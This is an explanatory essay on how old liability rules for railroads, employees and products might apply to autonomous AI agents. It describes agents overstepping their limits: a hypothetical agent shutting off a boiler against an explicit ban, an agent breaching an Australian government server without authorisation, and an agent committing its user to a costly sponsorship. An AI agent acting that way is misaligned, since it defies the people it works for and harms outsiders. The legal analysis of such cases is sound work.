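# Old liability rules for railroads, elevators and cars, and which of them fit autonomous AI agents

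## Terms, and one example to test the old rules on

Tort law decides when a person who has suffered harm can make someone else pay for it. Many American accident rules took shape around machines. When railroads, elevators and cars were new, courts and legislatures had to choose whether the machine's operator, its owner, its maker or the victim would bear the cost of injuries. AI agents raise the same choice. An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to pursue a goal, taking actions itself with little step-by-step direction. The older rules offer answers that have already been tried, and one practical test for comparing them is whether, under each one, a firm that uses an agent would find it worth paying to make the agent behave as it should.

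### AI agents and the parties around them

An ordinary program carries out responses that a programmer fixed in advance. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, compares it to a vending machine, which dispenses a drink when someone inserts a coin and presses a button. A machine-learning system, such as a spam filter, instead derives its own rules from examples of sorted email, and its makers cannot foresee every result. An agent can also act on its results by sending messages, placing orders or changing settings, with few or no people watching. Herbosch also counts partly supervised systems as agents. This is sensible for liability, because a firm can nearly always point to some employee who might have been watching.

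The developer is the firm that trains the model or builds the agent (these may be separate companies). The deployer is the firm or person that puts the agent to work for its own purposes. Users instruct the agent or rely on what it does from day to day, and are often the deployer's own staff. Outsiders never chose the agent and may not know it exists. Herbosch contrasts a driver who decides to use a self-driving car with a patient whose hospital uses AI without the patient's knowledge. Unlike the driver, the patient can't weigh the risk or shop around.

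### The flooded clinic

Suppose a firm that manages buildings buys an agent from a developer to run heating and repairs. The firm tells the agent to cut energy costs but never to touch the boilers in occupied buildings. In January the agent shuts one off anyway. The pipes burst and flood the clinic next door. The firm gave no faulty order, and no human decided to shut off the boiler.

The firm is the deployer and the clinic is an outsider. The failure was one of alignment, which means making an agent's aims and conduct match what the law requires and what the people responsible for the agent want. The developer and the firm could both have spent money to make the failure less likely, though on different things. The developer can spend on training, for instance by giving the model many practice cases in which a goal conflicts with a prohibition and correcting it whenever it breaks the prohibition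 to reach the goal. It can also pay for tests before sale, such as tests in simulated buildings during a simulated cold spell.

The deployer usually cannot retrain the model, but it can pay more for one with a better record, try the agent in an empty building first, and employ someone to watch the alerts. It can also restrict the agent's permissions, so that the agent can read a boiler's temperature but needs a person's approval to switch the boiler off. This restriction would have prevented the flood whatever the agent's goal was, and it is probably the cheapest of these measures.

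### Who answers, and for what

Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. American courts often judge reasonable care by weighing the burden of a precaution against its benefit. Gifford (2018), in *Technological Triggers to Tort Revolutions*, cites the best-known version of this test, Judge Learned Hand's 1947 formula, under which a defendant is negligent if the burden of a precaution was less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. Since the firm gave a correct order, the clinic would have to show carelessness elsewhere, perhaps in the open permission or the lack of a frost alarm.

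Under strict liability, the defendant pays whether or not anyone was careless. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell 2005) describes negligence as the dominant rule and strict liability as reserved mainly for especially dangerous activities, such as using explosives.

Vicarious liability is liability for a wrong committed by someone else, such as an employee or a person driving the owner's car with permission. An employer can be liable even if it was careful, but only for acts within the scope of employment. A human caretaker who shut off the boiler to save fuel would probably be within that scope even though the firm had forbidden it, because a ban on one way of doing a job does not by itself take the act outside the job. A caretaker who flooded the clinic over a private grudge would probably be outside it. An AI agent raises a problem before the question of scope, because vicarious liability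 normally requires a wrong by somebody and software is not a legal person that can commit one. A court would have to ask what a careful caretaker would have done and treat the agent's departure from that as if it were negligence.

Negligent entrustment looks similar, but here the owner is personally at fault for handing a dangerous thing to someone the owner knows, or should know, is unfit to use it. The usual example is lending a car to a drunk friend. The building firm could be liable under this rule if, say, the agent had already overridden a prohibition in November and the firm had left it running.

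A business is ordinarily not liable for the carelessness of an independent contractor. A non-delegable duty is an exception, because whoever holds it is liable for a breach even after hiring a contractor to perform it. If the law placed a non-delegable duty on building managers to keep their pipes from flooding the neighbors, the firm could not avoid liability by blaming the developer.

The clinic's main claim against the developer would be for a product defect. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the maker's own design, a design defect is a danger in the design itself, and a warning defect is a failure to tell buyers about a risk. Courts hold makers strictly liable for manufacturing defects. For the other two, Gifford finds that most courts have in substance returned to negligence. They weigh a design's risks against the cost of a safer one, and an influential restatement of the law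 requires the victim to show that a reasonable alternative design existed. Herbosch argues that inadequate training data should count as a manufacturing defect, which would bring it under strict liability. That classification is open to doubt, because every copy of a badly trained model has the same flaw, and a flaw in every copy usually indicates a design defect.

### Care and activity

Liability can affect how safely people do something, which economists call care, and how much of it they do, which they call activity. In Shavell's example of driving, speed is a matter of care and the decision to drive at all is a matter of activity.

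Let *x* be the cost of the care a driver takes on one trip, *p(x)* the chance of an accident given that care, and *h* the harm if an accident happens. The full cost of the trip is *x + p(x)h*, and the best level of care, *x\**, minimizes that sum. Under strict liability the driver pays both parts and so chooses *x\**. Under negligence, if courts set the standard at *x\**, the driver also chooses *x\**, because taking less care would make the driver liable and taking more would cost money without benefiting the driver.

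Strict liability and negligence lead drivers to take different numbers of trips. Suppose proper care costs $2 a trip in lost time, and even a careful driver has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a $300,000 injury, which adds an expected cost of $3. A trip worth $4 to the driver then costs $5 in total and should not happen. Under strict liability the driver bears the full $5 and stays home, but under negligence a careful driver bears only the $2 and makes the trip.

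Strict liability also requires less information from courts, since a judge needs to know only the harm and its cause, while for negligence the judge must also work out what the best care would have been and what the defendant actually did. Shavell gives the example of how often a driver checks the mirror, which a court cannot observe and so cannot include in the standard of care. Much spending on alignment is similarly hard for a court to observe. A judge can see that the firm left the agent with access to the boiler switch, but will find it far harder to judge whether the developer's training included enough cases of conflicting instructions. A negligence rule will therefore tend to give weak incentives for such training.

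All of this assumes a defendant who can pay. A party is judgment-proof if it has too little money or insurance to pay for the harm it may cause. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986) gives the example of an injurer with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm. The injurer treats a $100,000 liability as if it were $30,000, and so may spend too little on care and take up activities that are not worth their risk. Insurance does not easily solve this problem, because 70% of the premium for full coverage would pay for losses the injurer would not otherwise bear.

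Shavell also found that the shortfall in care is smaller under negligence. Some parties with few assets will take proper care because it removes their liability altogether, whereas under strict liability it only makes a payout less likely. The case for strict liability therefore depends partly on how well funded AI deployers are. An agent owns nothing, so if the law made the software itself liable, the clinic would receive nothing unless someone else had to fund or insure the agent.

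### Losses of money alone

Most of the old machine cases concern personal injury or property damage. Herbosch notes that only a small fraction of AI applications involve physical harm, and much of the damage software can do is purely financial, such as a payment to the wrong account or a canceled order. The economic-loss rule, which restricts tort claims for pure economic loss, may then apply. *The Economic Loss Rule* (Farnsworth, 2016) defines pure economic loss as financial loss unaccompanied by personal injury or property damage.

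Some courts state the rule broadly: people are not liable for negligence that costs a stranger only money. These courts then make exceptions for claims against professionals, negligent misrepresentation and claims by fishermen. Farnsworth thinks the exceptions have made the broad version nearly useless. He prefers a narrower rule, that tort law gives no remedy for pure economic loss caused by negligence in negotiating or performing a contract. If a toaster explodes, anyone it injures can sue the seller in tort, but if it just doesn't work, the buyer must rely on contract law. A separate rule covers economic losses that result from harm to someone else. If a trucker destroys a bridge, for example, the restaurant on the far side cannot recover for lost customers.

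Farnsworth gives two reasons for these limits. People with a contract can settle such risks between themselves, and liability for every financial loss that follows from an accident might have no end. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts* (2020), for which Farnsworth was the reporter, covers this field, but a restatement does not bind state courts, which have set different limits.

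The clinic's soaked floors and equipment are property damage, so the rule does not bar its claim. A pharmacy down the street that depends on the clinic's patients would probably recover nothing. Suppose instead that the agent mistakenly tells the clinic's bank that the clinic has an unpaid repair bill, and the bank withdraws a loan. Neither of Farnsworth's reasons applies strongly here, because the clinic has no contract with the firm through which it could have protected itself, and there is only one victim with one loss. A court that followed the broad version of the rule would still start from a presumption against the clinic's negligence claim. Where courts do that, deployers have much less reason to check their agents' correspondence than to prevent boiler accidents.

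### Two guides to the history

Gifford's article also models why liability rules change when technology does, using four factors: how often the technology injures people, how severely, how hard it is for victims to prove their claims, and how useful society thinks the technology is. More frequent or more severe injuries are a reason to drop the requirement of fault, because more victims need compensation, but also a reason to keep it, because a useful industry faces a larger bill. Difficulty of proof favors dropping the requirement. That can mean strict liability where claims are large, or a no-fault scheme that pays limited sums where claims are small compared with the trouble of proving them. Perceived usefulness favors keeping the requirement of fault.

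Gifford expected self-driving cars to have far fewer accidents, but expected proof to be harder, with lines of code as the evidence instead of broken parts. Gifford predicted a scheme like workers' compensation, under which victims need not prove who was at fault. The model is better at classifying past cases than at forecasting. Two of its four factors can point either way, and Gifford concedes that weighing them is a political choice. The model also concerns which rule a society is likely to adopt, which may not be the rule that gets a deployer to spend money on alignment. In the flooded clinic example, proof is the factor that points most clearly in one direction, because the firm and the developer hold the agent's logs and settings.

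The legal scholar Kyle Graham warned in a 2012 article, *Of Frightened Horses and Autonomous Vehicles*, that the first lawsuits over an invention may be unlike the later ones, yet the rules they produce can last a surprisingly long time. Judges also draw analogies based on similarity of form, and these hold up poorly over time. Graham adds that uncertainty about whether a claim can succeed may keep victims out of court for years, so the early cases can be few as well as unrepresentative.

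The first car cases show this. In *Indiana Springs Co. v. Brown*, which arose from an accident in May 1902, the complaint described a loud red gasoline car, the first in its community, and a gentle horse that had never met one on the road. By 1905, a New York court said in *Murphy v. Wait* that such accidents were common and lawsuits over them frequent. In that case, a frightened horse had overturned a wagon. New York already had a statute that required drivers to stop when someone with a restive horse raised a hand. Within a few decades, horses had mostly gone from the roads, and collisions between cars were the main problem.

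Some evidence suggests that early judgments on autonomous machines could be skewed too. In *Judging Autonomous Vehicles* (2022), Rachlinski and Wistrich gave 967 American trial judges descriptions of an accident involving either a self-driving car or a human driver. The judges assigned more responsibility to the self-driving car than to the human driver for the same accident. In a separate experiment, they awarded more compensation for the same injuries when the car was self-driving. These were written scenarios about cars, without lawyers or a real trial, so we can only guess how far the result applies to an agent that runs heating.

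The choice of analogy may matter more. *Putting the Reins on Autonomous Vehicle Liability* lists elevators, autopilots and human beings among the comparisons proposed for self-driving cars, argues for comparing them to horses instead, and predicts that the choice will significantly affect who is liable. If a judge sees the building firm's agent as a sophisticated thermostat, the clinic's claim is mainly about a defective product and falls on the developer. If the judge sees it as a caretaker, the firm pays as an employer would. If the judge sees it as an independent contractor, the firm may owe nothing unless it chose or supervised the agent carelessly or had a duty it could not delegate.

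## What courts and legislatures have said so far about harm by AI agents

Courts have decided very little about harm caused by AI agents acting autonomously. Two of the best-known North American cases concern simpler systems, an airline's chatbot and a tool for screening job applicants. In each case, the tribunal could treat a company as having acted, so it did not have to decide whether software can commit a wrong.

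### A chatbot and a hiring tool

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot answered that customers who had already traveled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of buying the ticket. The answer linked to a page with the airline's actual policy, which did not allow applications after travel. Moffatt paid $1,630.36 for two flights, and Air Canada refused to refund the difference.

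In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ruled mostly in Moffatt's favor. Air Canada had argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including the chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission", because the chatbot was just part of the airline's website. It found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and ordered the airline to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees. Air Canada said it would comply.

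The decision carries little formal weight. The tribunal hears small claims of up to $5,000, as the law firm Lerners LLP notes in *it was my chatbot not me*, and its rulings do not bind the courts. Still, its reasoning comes close to strict liability in practice. The tribunal did not examine how Air Canada had built or tested the chatbot, and inferred carelessness largely from the wrong answer and the airline's failure to explain it. But Moffatt was a customer who had relied on what the chatbot wrote, whereas the flooded clinic was not the building firm's customer and relied on nothing the agent told it.

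*Mobley v. Workday* is a federal lawsuit in California against a company whose software screens job applicants for employers. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than a hundred jobs through Workday's platform and got none, and that one rejection came in the middle of the night, less than an hour after he applied. American discrimination statutes cover employers and their agents, meaning people or firms that act on their behalf. Workday argued that it only supplied software. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let the case continue on the theory that Workday was an agent because employers had given it part of a recruiter's job, rejecting some candidates and recommending others. In May 2025 she gave preliminary permission for the age claim to proceed on behalf of other applicants aged forty and over. Workday denies that its software discriminates,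 and neither ruling decided whether it does.

The agent in this case is Workday, a company that can owe duties and pay damages, not its software. The 2024 ruling suggests that a developer whose product takes over a decision may share the deployer's liability for it. The clinic could use the ruling only by analogy, because the court was interpreting statutes that explicitly mention agents, and no such statute covers floods.

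### What legislatures have changed

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, reads the law as rejecting autonomy as a complete excuse without settling how to divide responsibility between user and developer. Defendants can still argue that they did not cause the harm, that they could not have foreseen it or that someone else shares the fault.

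The statute also creates no new claim. If the clinic sued in California, the building firm could not defend itself by arguing that the agent shut off the boiler on its own, but it could argue that it had bought a reputable product and told the agent to leave the boilers alone. The clinic would still have to prove that a reasonable firm would have done more, that doing more would have prevented the flood, and how much the flood cost.

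The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, would have made such proof easier while keeping fault as the basis of liability. If a claimant showed fault, courts could in some circumstances have presumed that the fault caused the AI system's output. They could also have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement, and did so that October. Each member country's own law therefore still governs claims based on fault, alongside a new EU directive on defective products that covers software.

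American legislators have proposed more AI liability rules than they have passed. A 2025 Rhode Island bill, S 358, would have made developers of advanced models strictly liable to people other than the user when a model did something that would be negligence, an intentional tort or a crime if an adult human had done it. In Congress, Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025 to create a federal product-liability claim against AI developers and, in some circumstances, deployers. By contrast, Senator Cynthia Lummis had introduced the RISE Act that June to protect developers from some lawsuits over tools used by professionals such as doctors and lawyers, provided the developers published certain information about their models. None of the three bills passed in 2025. The debate over exemptions continued in September 2026, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent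 told lawmakers that he opposed one for AI labs, according to *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (Tucker, 2026).

### The Medicare breach

In June 2026, an AI agent harmed an outsider by breaching a government server in Australia. OpenAI had asked the agent, which was internal to the company, to research medical spending. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Early on 19 June, it tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to a statistics portal belonging to Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the country's public health insurance. It found a way to make the server carry out its instructions without a password, then retrieved public and non-public data, read parts of program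 files and settings, and created a small test file.

Neither OpenAI nor the government found evidence that the agent had reached patient records, according to *When AI Agents Break In, Governments Shouldn't Be Stuck With the Cleanup* (Stone, 2026). The harm was mostly the work created for security staff at Services Australia, who had to confirm the flaw, investigate what the agent had done and repair the system. Analysts worked on it overnight.

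Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said in September that there would "obviously be legal consequences". A taskforce was to consider what the police and parliament might do, according to Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026). On 1 December, Information Age listed the results as the taskforce, a rapid review by government agencies and more support for AI safety legislation in 2027. It listed no prosecution or payment.

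Such a case is hard to prosecute because computer offenses usually require intent or knowledge. Blaine Hattie, an Australian lawyer, told Information Age that an AI agent has no legal personality and so cannot have either. A prosecutor would have to prove that the person or company that deployed it had the required state of mind, which is very difficult if the agent did something nobody directed or foresaw. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google have all disclosed that their models broke into other organizations' systems. Kiran Raj, a former U.S. Justice Department official, told Tucker that an agent's intention would be hard to attribute to the company. But Michael Zweiback, a former federal prosecutor, thought prosecutors could use existing statutes against a company that tested its agents recklessly.

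A civil claim might not do much better, at least in the United States. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan considers a very similar hypothetical case. A model repeatedly enters someone's online database and damages nothing, but the owner spends heavily to understand the threat and guard against it. Ramakrishnan concludes that existing tort law offers the owner no remedy, and cites a 2003 case in which California's highest court denied Intel a remedy for unwanted emails that had not harmed its computers. An Australian court would apply its own law and might decide differently.

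The delay in reporting the breach is easier to analyze than the breach itself. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August but did not email Services Australia until 10 September. The email went to an inbox for tips from the public, where staff noticed it about a day and a half later. Stone argues that although the software may have acted against its creators' intentions, OpenAI was responsible for telling the government once it knew. A duty to report would apply to people, who can decide when to send an email, so it avoids the question of who is responsible for an agent's actions. The national AI standards that Australia expects in 2027 may include such a duty.

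### Why there may be no wrong to pass on

A human caretaker who carelessly shut off the boiler would have committed a tort by breaking a duty owed to the neighbors, and the firm would be vicariously liable for it.

An agent does not fit the first step of this reasoning, because only a legal person can owe a duty. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, describe AI under current law as property that has no rights, bears no duties and so incurs no direct liability. Idaho and Utah have statutes that expressly deny it personhood. If the agent owed the clinic no duty, it broke none and committed no tort, and so there is nothing for vicarious liability to pass on to the firm. The clinic must show that the firm or the developer was itself careless, or that the product was defective. (Legislatures could also give agents a legal entity of their own, which would need money behind it.)

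This gap gives the firm a reason to prefer software even when software is no safer. Suppose a caretaker and an agent each have a 1 in 1,000 chance per winter of causing a $200,000 flood that no court could trace to a careless decision by management. The firm's expected liability is $200 a winter with the caretaker and zero with the agent. An agent with half the risk would prevent $100 of expected harm each winter, but liability would give the firm no reason to pay even $50 more for it unless a court knew enough about the two products to find that choosing the cheaper one was careless.

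### Judging the agent as if it were a person

In *AI Entities as AI Agents* (2020), Anat Lior compares an AI system to an employee and the party behind it to an employer. If the system's conduct would have been a tort had a person done it, the court would apply the rule on employers' liability to that party. Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin reach a similar position in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024). Since software has no intentions, they would apply objective standards to its conduct and hold the people and companies behind it responsible. They also argue that using an AI agent instead of a human one should not lower anyone's duty of care.

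Legislators have already written this kind of test. Rhode Island's bill used it to make developers liable. Ramakrishnan points out that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which require large developers to plan for severe risks, use it to define some of those risks. The California law covers a model that, without meaningful human oversight, does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it.

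The employer analogy fits the flooded clinic well, since a caretaker who did the same would plainly be careless and probably still within the scope of employment. The firm would therefore pay without any inquiry into its managers' conduct, which would give it a direct financial reason to remove the agent's access to the boiler switch and to pay more for a model that obeys prohibitions. The analogy also fits the Medicare breach, since the agent broke in to find the figures OpenAI had asked for. A human researcher who did that would be acting wrongly, but arguably within the scope of the work.

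Ramakrishnan thinks the analogy works fairly well for conduct that would be intentional in a human, such as fraud, but badly for negligence. A model sometimes produces an answer without any intelligible reasoning that a court could call careless. A court could instead compare the model's error rate with that of human professionals, but if most doctors already use the same diagnostic model, the comparison is circular. Some agents also do jobs that no human does. Ramakrishnan's example is a general assistant that runs a smart home and burns it down. The building firm's agent could raise the same difficulty if it adjusted the heating in four hundred buildings every minute and flooded one because its forecast was slightly wrong. No caretaker has ever worked like that, so a court would have no obvious standard of comparison.

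The analogy can also leave out carelessness by people. Ramakrishnan imagines a model that tells a user that a poisonous mushroom is edible because its developer connected it to an unreliable database. The developer was careless, but the model may have behaved reasonably given the information it had. In the building firm's case, the firm might have never replaced a broken sensor, which then showed that a freezing building was warm. A careful caretaker might also have trusted the reading and turned the boiler down, and the clinic would then have to sue over the failure to replace the sensor.

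Most of these objections concern developers. Ramakrishnan notes that a developer who publishes a model for anyone to download can't sensibly be treated as the employer of every copy. But the building firm resembles an employer because it chose the agent's task, gave it access to the boilers and profits from its work. The analogy is therefore more convincing for deployers, as long as people can still sue for negligence in cases like the broken sensor.

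### Looking for a careless human

Ramakrishnan would have courts ask whether the developer acted reasonably in releasing a model that might behave dangerously, rather than whether the model itself was "negligent". Jack Nelson, the security chief and deputy general counsel of the software company Ivanti, took a similar view, telling Tucker that a developer is like a tiger's owner who leaves the cage unlocked. The owner did not want the tiger to hurt anyone but knew that it could.

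As the database example showed, ordinary negligence law would leave many people harmed by agents without a claim, so Ramakrishnan proposes two changes. One is a new duty on developers to take reasonable care not to release agents that do what would be an intentional tort or a crime if a human did it. The duty would cover some purely financial losses, such as those caused when an agent defrauds a stranger to keep its user's business profitable. Ramakrishnan finds some support in a 2023 decision of New York's highest court, which let a fraud victim sue an investment bank for negligently supervising the employee responsible. Large developers have also promised governments that they will guard against such behavior.

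The other change would let a victim take the case to a jury when a model has clearly malfunctioned, without further evidence of what the developer did wrong. Courts already allow something similar for products that fail in obvious ways, and for the kind of accident that ordinarily happens only when someone has been careless. Ramakrishnan thinks victims of AI need this help because few independent experts could testify for them. Former employees of the large AI companies founded many of the leading outside testing groups, and those groups depend on the companies for access to models.

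This would help the clinic considerably. An agent that shuts off a boiler after being explicitly told not to has violated a clear expectation of safety, so the claim against the developer would reach a jury. The developer could still win by showing that it had trained and tested the model carefully, which gives it a reason to do that work and keep records. The building firm is less exposed because Ramakrishnan designed the rule for developers. The clinic would probably still need to show that giving the agent access to the boiler switch was careless.

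Ramakrishnan also warns that liability of any kind can discourage a developer from looking for harm it may have caused. OpenAI discovered the Medicare breach by reviewing billions of its own past agent runs, and the agency might otherwise never have known. A company that expected a lawsuit for every incident it found would have less reason to do such a review. Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures could allow extra damages when a developer fails to discover or disclose a harm, and argues that regulation before release is necessary in any case.

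### Asking who planned the harmful step

Yao starts from the record of what the human and the agent did together. The framework draws on the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of shared planning, in which people who act together adjust their plans to one another as they go. Agents can imitate this without sharing a plan, and Yao expects harm where the imitation fails. A court would use the log to answer four questions about the harmful step. Did a human set an overall goal? Does a chain of smaller steps connect that goal to the harm? Was the step within the agent's declared abilities and permissions? Was it a high-risk step, such as one that was irreversible or affected a third party, that the agent took without asking for confirmation?

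The answers determine which older rule applies. If a person controlled the system step by step, it was a tool, and ordinary product liability law applies. If a person followed the system's advice, the court considers whether the system disclosed how uncertain the advice was and whether the person checked it. If the agent chose how to pursue a goal set by a person, Yao compares it to an independent contractor. If the agent replaced that goal with its own, Yao compares it to an employee on a "frolic", the legal term for a departure so large that the employer is no longer responsible. The user is then not liable, and the developer is strictly liable for a defective design.

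Yao applies this to an incident from early 2026. Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or some meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. Overnight, the agent agreed that he would pay 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000, for a corporate sponsorship. The sponsorship was a means to the goal Heyneman had set, so Yao treats the agent like a contractor and first considers the responsibility of whoever let it make financial commitments without limiting its spending or requiring it to ask for approval.

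The clinic's case has the same structure. The log would record the goal of cutting energy costs, and turning off a boiler is an obvious way to do that. The agent had technical permission but not the firm's consent, and it took a high-risk step without asking. Under the contractor comparison, the firm would not automatically be liable, and responsibility would fall on the developer or deployer that left the agent unconstrained. But the building firm is both the client that set the goal and the deployer that left the agent able to turn off the boiler, and it is unclear under Yao's categories which role should decide its liability. A firm might also protect itself by giving vaguer orders, because the less it says about how to do the job, the more the agent resembles a contractor. Yao partly addresses this by allowing courts to count it against users if they knowingly gave an agent broad autonomy.

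The treatment of frolics also has a weakness. When a human employee goes on a frolic, the victim can still sue the employee, but when an AI agent does, the victim can sue only the developer. Under Yao's strict liability, the victim must then prove a design defect, which most American courts now judge by a standard close to negligence.

Yao's practical proposals may be more useful than the categories. Under them, a reasonable agent would ask before high-risk actions, show how certain it is, check periodically that it is still pursuing the user's goal and keep logs that nobody can secretly alter. A court can verify most of these features far more easily than it can judge a model's training. If a company's logs are missing, the court could assume they would have hurt its case, much as the tribunal in *Moffatt* accepted the customer's figure for the reduced fare when Air Canada offered no other.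 Yao admits that people may get used to approving every request without reading it. A developer could also add the approval step without teaching the model to respect a prohibition, leaving the clinic to depend on whether a tired employee reads the message before approving it.

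## Railroads and the public: forfeited engines, injured passengers and sparks

Under the old English rule of the deodand, an object or animal that caused a person's death was forfeited to the Crown, even if no one had done wrong. "Deodand" comes from the Latin for a thing that must be given to God. The jury at the inquest, a public inquiry into the death, chose the object and set its value, and the owner often paid that sum instead of giving up the object.

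Juries applied the rule loosely. Kirton-Darling, in *Searching for pigeons in the belfry*, describes a man who climbed into a church belfry in 1272 to look for two pigeons and fell to his death. The jury named the ladder, worth sixpence, that he had used to get in, although he had not fallen from it. The local prior paid a fine for taking the ladder, and Kirton-Darling suspects the jury held the prior partly responsible for the death.

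Lord Campbell, a lawyer who wanted to abolish the rule, explained it to the House of Lords in 1845 in a speech recorded in Hansard. If another man took Campbell's sword without permission and killed someone with it, Campbell would lose the sword. If a man fell from a moving coach and died under its wheel, the forfeit would include the coach, the horses and even the passengers' luggage.

### Juries against the railways

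By then, juries were using the rule against railway companies, whose engines were valuable. In 1840 they imposed deodands of £500, £800 and £2,000. On Christmas Eve 1841, a Great Western Railway train hit a landslide at Sonning, west of London. The company had put the third-class coaches close to the engine, in front of heavy goods, and the goods crushed the coaches. Nine people died. The jury attached "great blame" to the company and imposed a deodand of £1,000, although the coroner was reluctant.

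*The Times* reported that friends of the dead would receive £100 each. Some of them wrote to the local lord of the manor, a Mr. Palmer, because the Crown had granted many landowners the right to collect deodands. He replied that he might not be entitled to the money. The railway's accounts show no payment to him, according to Kirton-Darling, though the company paid hospital bills for the injured.

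Campbell complained that juries had reversed the law by imposing no deodand when the owner was blameless, which was when the law required one, and a large one when the owner had been careless. The Court of Queen's Bench, which reviewed inquests, quashed nearly all of these awards. One ground was that gross negligence amounted to manslaughter, so a jury that recorded it should have returned a verdict against the guilty person instead of imposing a deodand.

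A railway kept an employee it knew to be guilty of serious offenses, and the employee caused a fatal accident. The jury imposed a deodand of £2,000. Thomas Wakley, a coroner and member of Parliament, had checked the paperwork with the Attorney-General beforehand, but the court still threw out the award.

Yet the deodand was almost the only financial penalty a company faced for killing someone. An injured passenger could sue, but the claim ended if the passenger died, and the family had no claim of its own. Campbell told the Lords in May 1846 that a railway company would be extremely sorry if it injured the Lord Chancellor but "would not care one farthing" if it killed him. In the same debate, recorded in Hansard, Lord Denman, the Lord Chief Justice, called deodands the only existing security against deaths from reckless conduct. Campbell therefore refused to abolish them unless Parliament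 also gave families a right to sue.

Parliament passed both measures in August 1846. The best objection to the old rule in the Commons debate, recorded in Hansard's *House Of Commons*, was that the payment depended on the value of the object, not the extent of the injury. One member defended the rule, arguing that deodands gave the poor cheap and quick compensation, and that families would now have to sue the railway's employee, who was usually "a man of straw" with no money. The House rejected his call for further study by 51 votes to 6.

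Campbell expected the new claims to be large enough to teach careless companies "a proper lesson", according to Hansard that month. Kirton-Darling is less impressed by the results, because families had to prove negligence and financial loss, many could not afford to sue, and the courts assumed that workers had accepted the risks of their jobs. Still, the new law based the payment on the loss, and a company has to take that loss into account to spend the right amount on safety.

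Suppose the flood at the clinic had killed a patient. The boiler would probably have escaped forfeiture because it was part of the building, and the old rule covered only movable things. If the jury chose the agent instead, it could value it as the firm's license, worth perhaps a few hundred dollars, or as the developer's underlying model, worth perhaps billions. Neither figure has anything to do with the death. Forfeiting the smaller amount would give the firm almost no reason to buy a safer agent, and forfeiting the larger could ruin the developer over a single accident.

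### A company for each agent

A recent proposal would also tie the owner's loss to what the machine holds. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) suggests a new legal entity called the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, owned by people and run by AI systems. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued in its own name. Each of its actions would carry a secure digital certificate, so that a victim could trace the action to the A-corp and then to its human owners.

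The A-corp would be liable for whatever any AI did with its certificate. It could not argue that a subordinate agent had exceeded its authority, which would avoid disputes about scope of employment. The owners would normally risk only what they had invested, but courts could hold them personally liable, for example if they had given the harmful order, created the agent negligently, mixed their money with the company's or left the business with too little capital.

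Damages from an A-corp would go to the victim, a clear improvement on the deodand, whose money went to the Crown or a local landowner. The proposal also aims to influence the machine, which no medieval jury tried to do. Arbel and colleagues argue that owners cannot foresee or watch everything an agent does, so penalties should fall on the agents as well. An agent needs money and computing power to reach its goal, whatever that is. If a judgment would take these away, a capable agent has a reason to avoid causing harm, whether or not it is conscious. A-corps run by reckless agents would also tend to run out of money and disappear.

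The effect on the owners is weaker. Suppose the building firm sets up an A-corp for its heating and puts $20,000 into it. As in the earlier comparison with a caretaker, the agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance each winter of causing a $200,000 flood. The expected harm is $200 a winter, but the firm can lose only $20,000, so its expected loss is $20. An agent with half the risk would prevent $100 of expected harm but save the firm only $10, so the firm would not pay $15 more for it.

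This is Shavell's judgment-proof problem, except that here the owner chooses how little money to put at risk. A railway could not run trains without valuable engines, so juries always had something substantial to forfeit. A heating agent needs little more than an account with a computing provider, and the firm could withdraw any savings every month. The A-corp could easily end up with too little money to pay damages, like the "man of straw" in the 1846 debate.

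Courts can sometimes hold the owners of an underfunded company liable for its debts, but victims cannot count on it. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), a man injured by a taxi sued a shareholder who had divided his fleet among ten companies, each with two cabs and the minimum insurance. New York's highest court held that this alone did not make the shareholder personally liable. A deployer could divide four hundred buildings among A-corps in the same way.

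The fund also seems unlikely to restrain the agent. A lawsuit over the flood might take three years, and by then the firm may have replaced the agent with a newer model. If the agent is useful, the firm may refill the account, so the agent loses nothing it needs. If the agent shut off the boiler because it misjudged how fast pipes freeze, the threat of a penalty would not have corrected its estimate. The threat should work best on a long-lived agent that manages its own budget and understands the harm it is about to do.

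Arbel and colleagues argue that making the owner pay deters nothing when the owner could not practicably have prevented the harm. That is true of the particular act, but liability can also affect whether the firm uses an agent, which one it buys and how many buildings it gives it. Arbel and colleagues are willing to expand owners' liability if experience shows a need. A simpler correction would be to require each A-corp to hold money or insurance equal to the harm it could plausibly cause. The firm would then bear something close to the full $200 through its premiums, provided the insurer could tell a safe agent from a dangerous one.

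### The conductor who disobeyed

In *Philadelphia and Reading Railroad Company v. Derby* (1852), a U.S. Supreme Court case, an employee had broken a direct order, as the building firm's agent did. Elias Derby, the president of another railroad, owned shares in the Philadelphia and Reading. In June 1848 he was touring its line as a guest of its president and paid no fare. They rode in the Ariel, a small engine the company kept for its officers and their friends.

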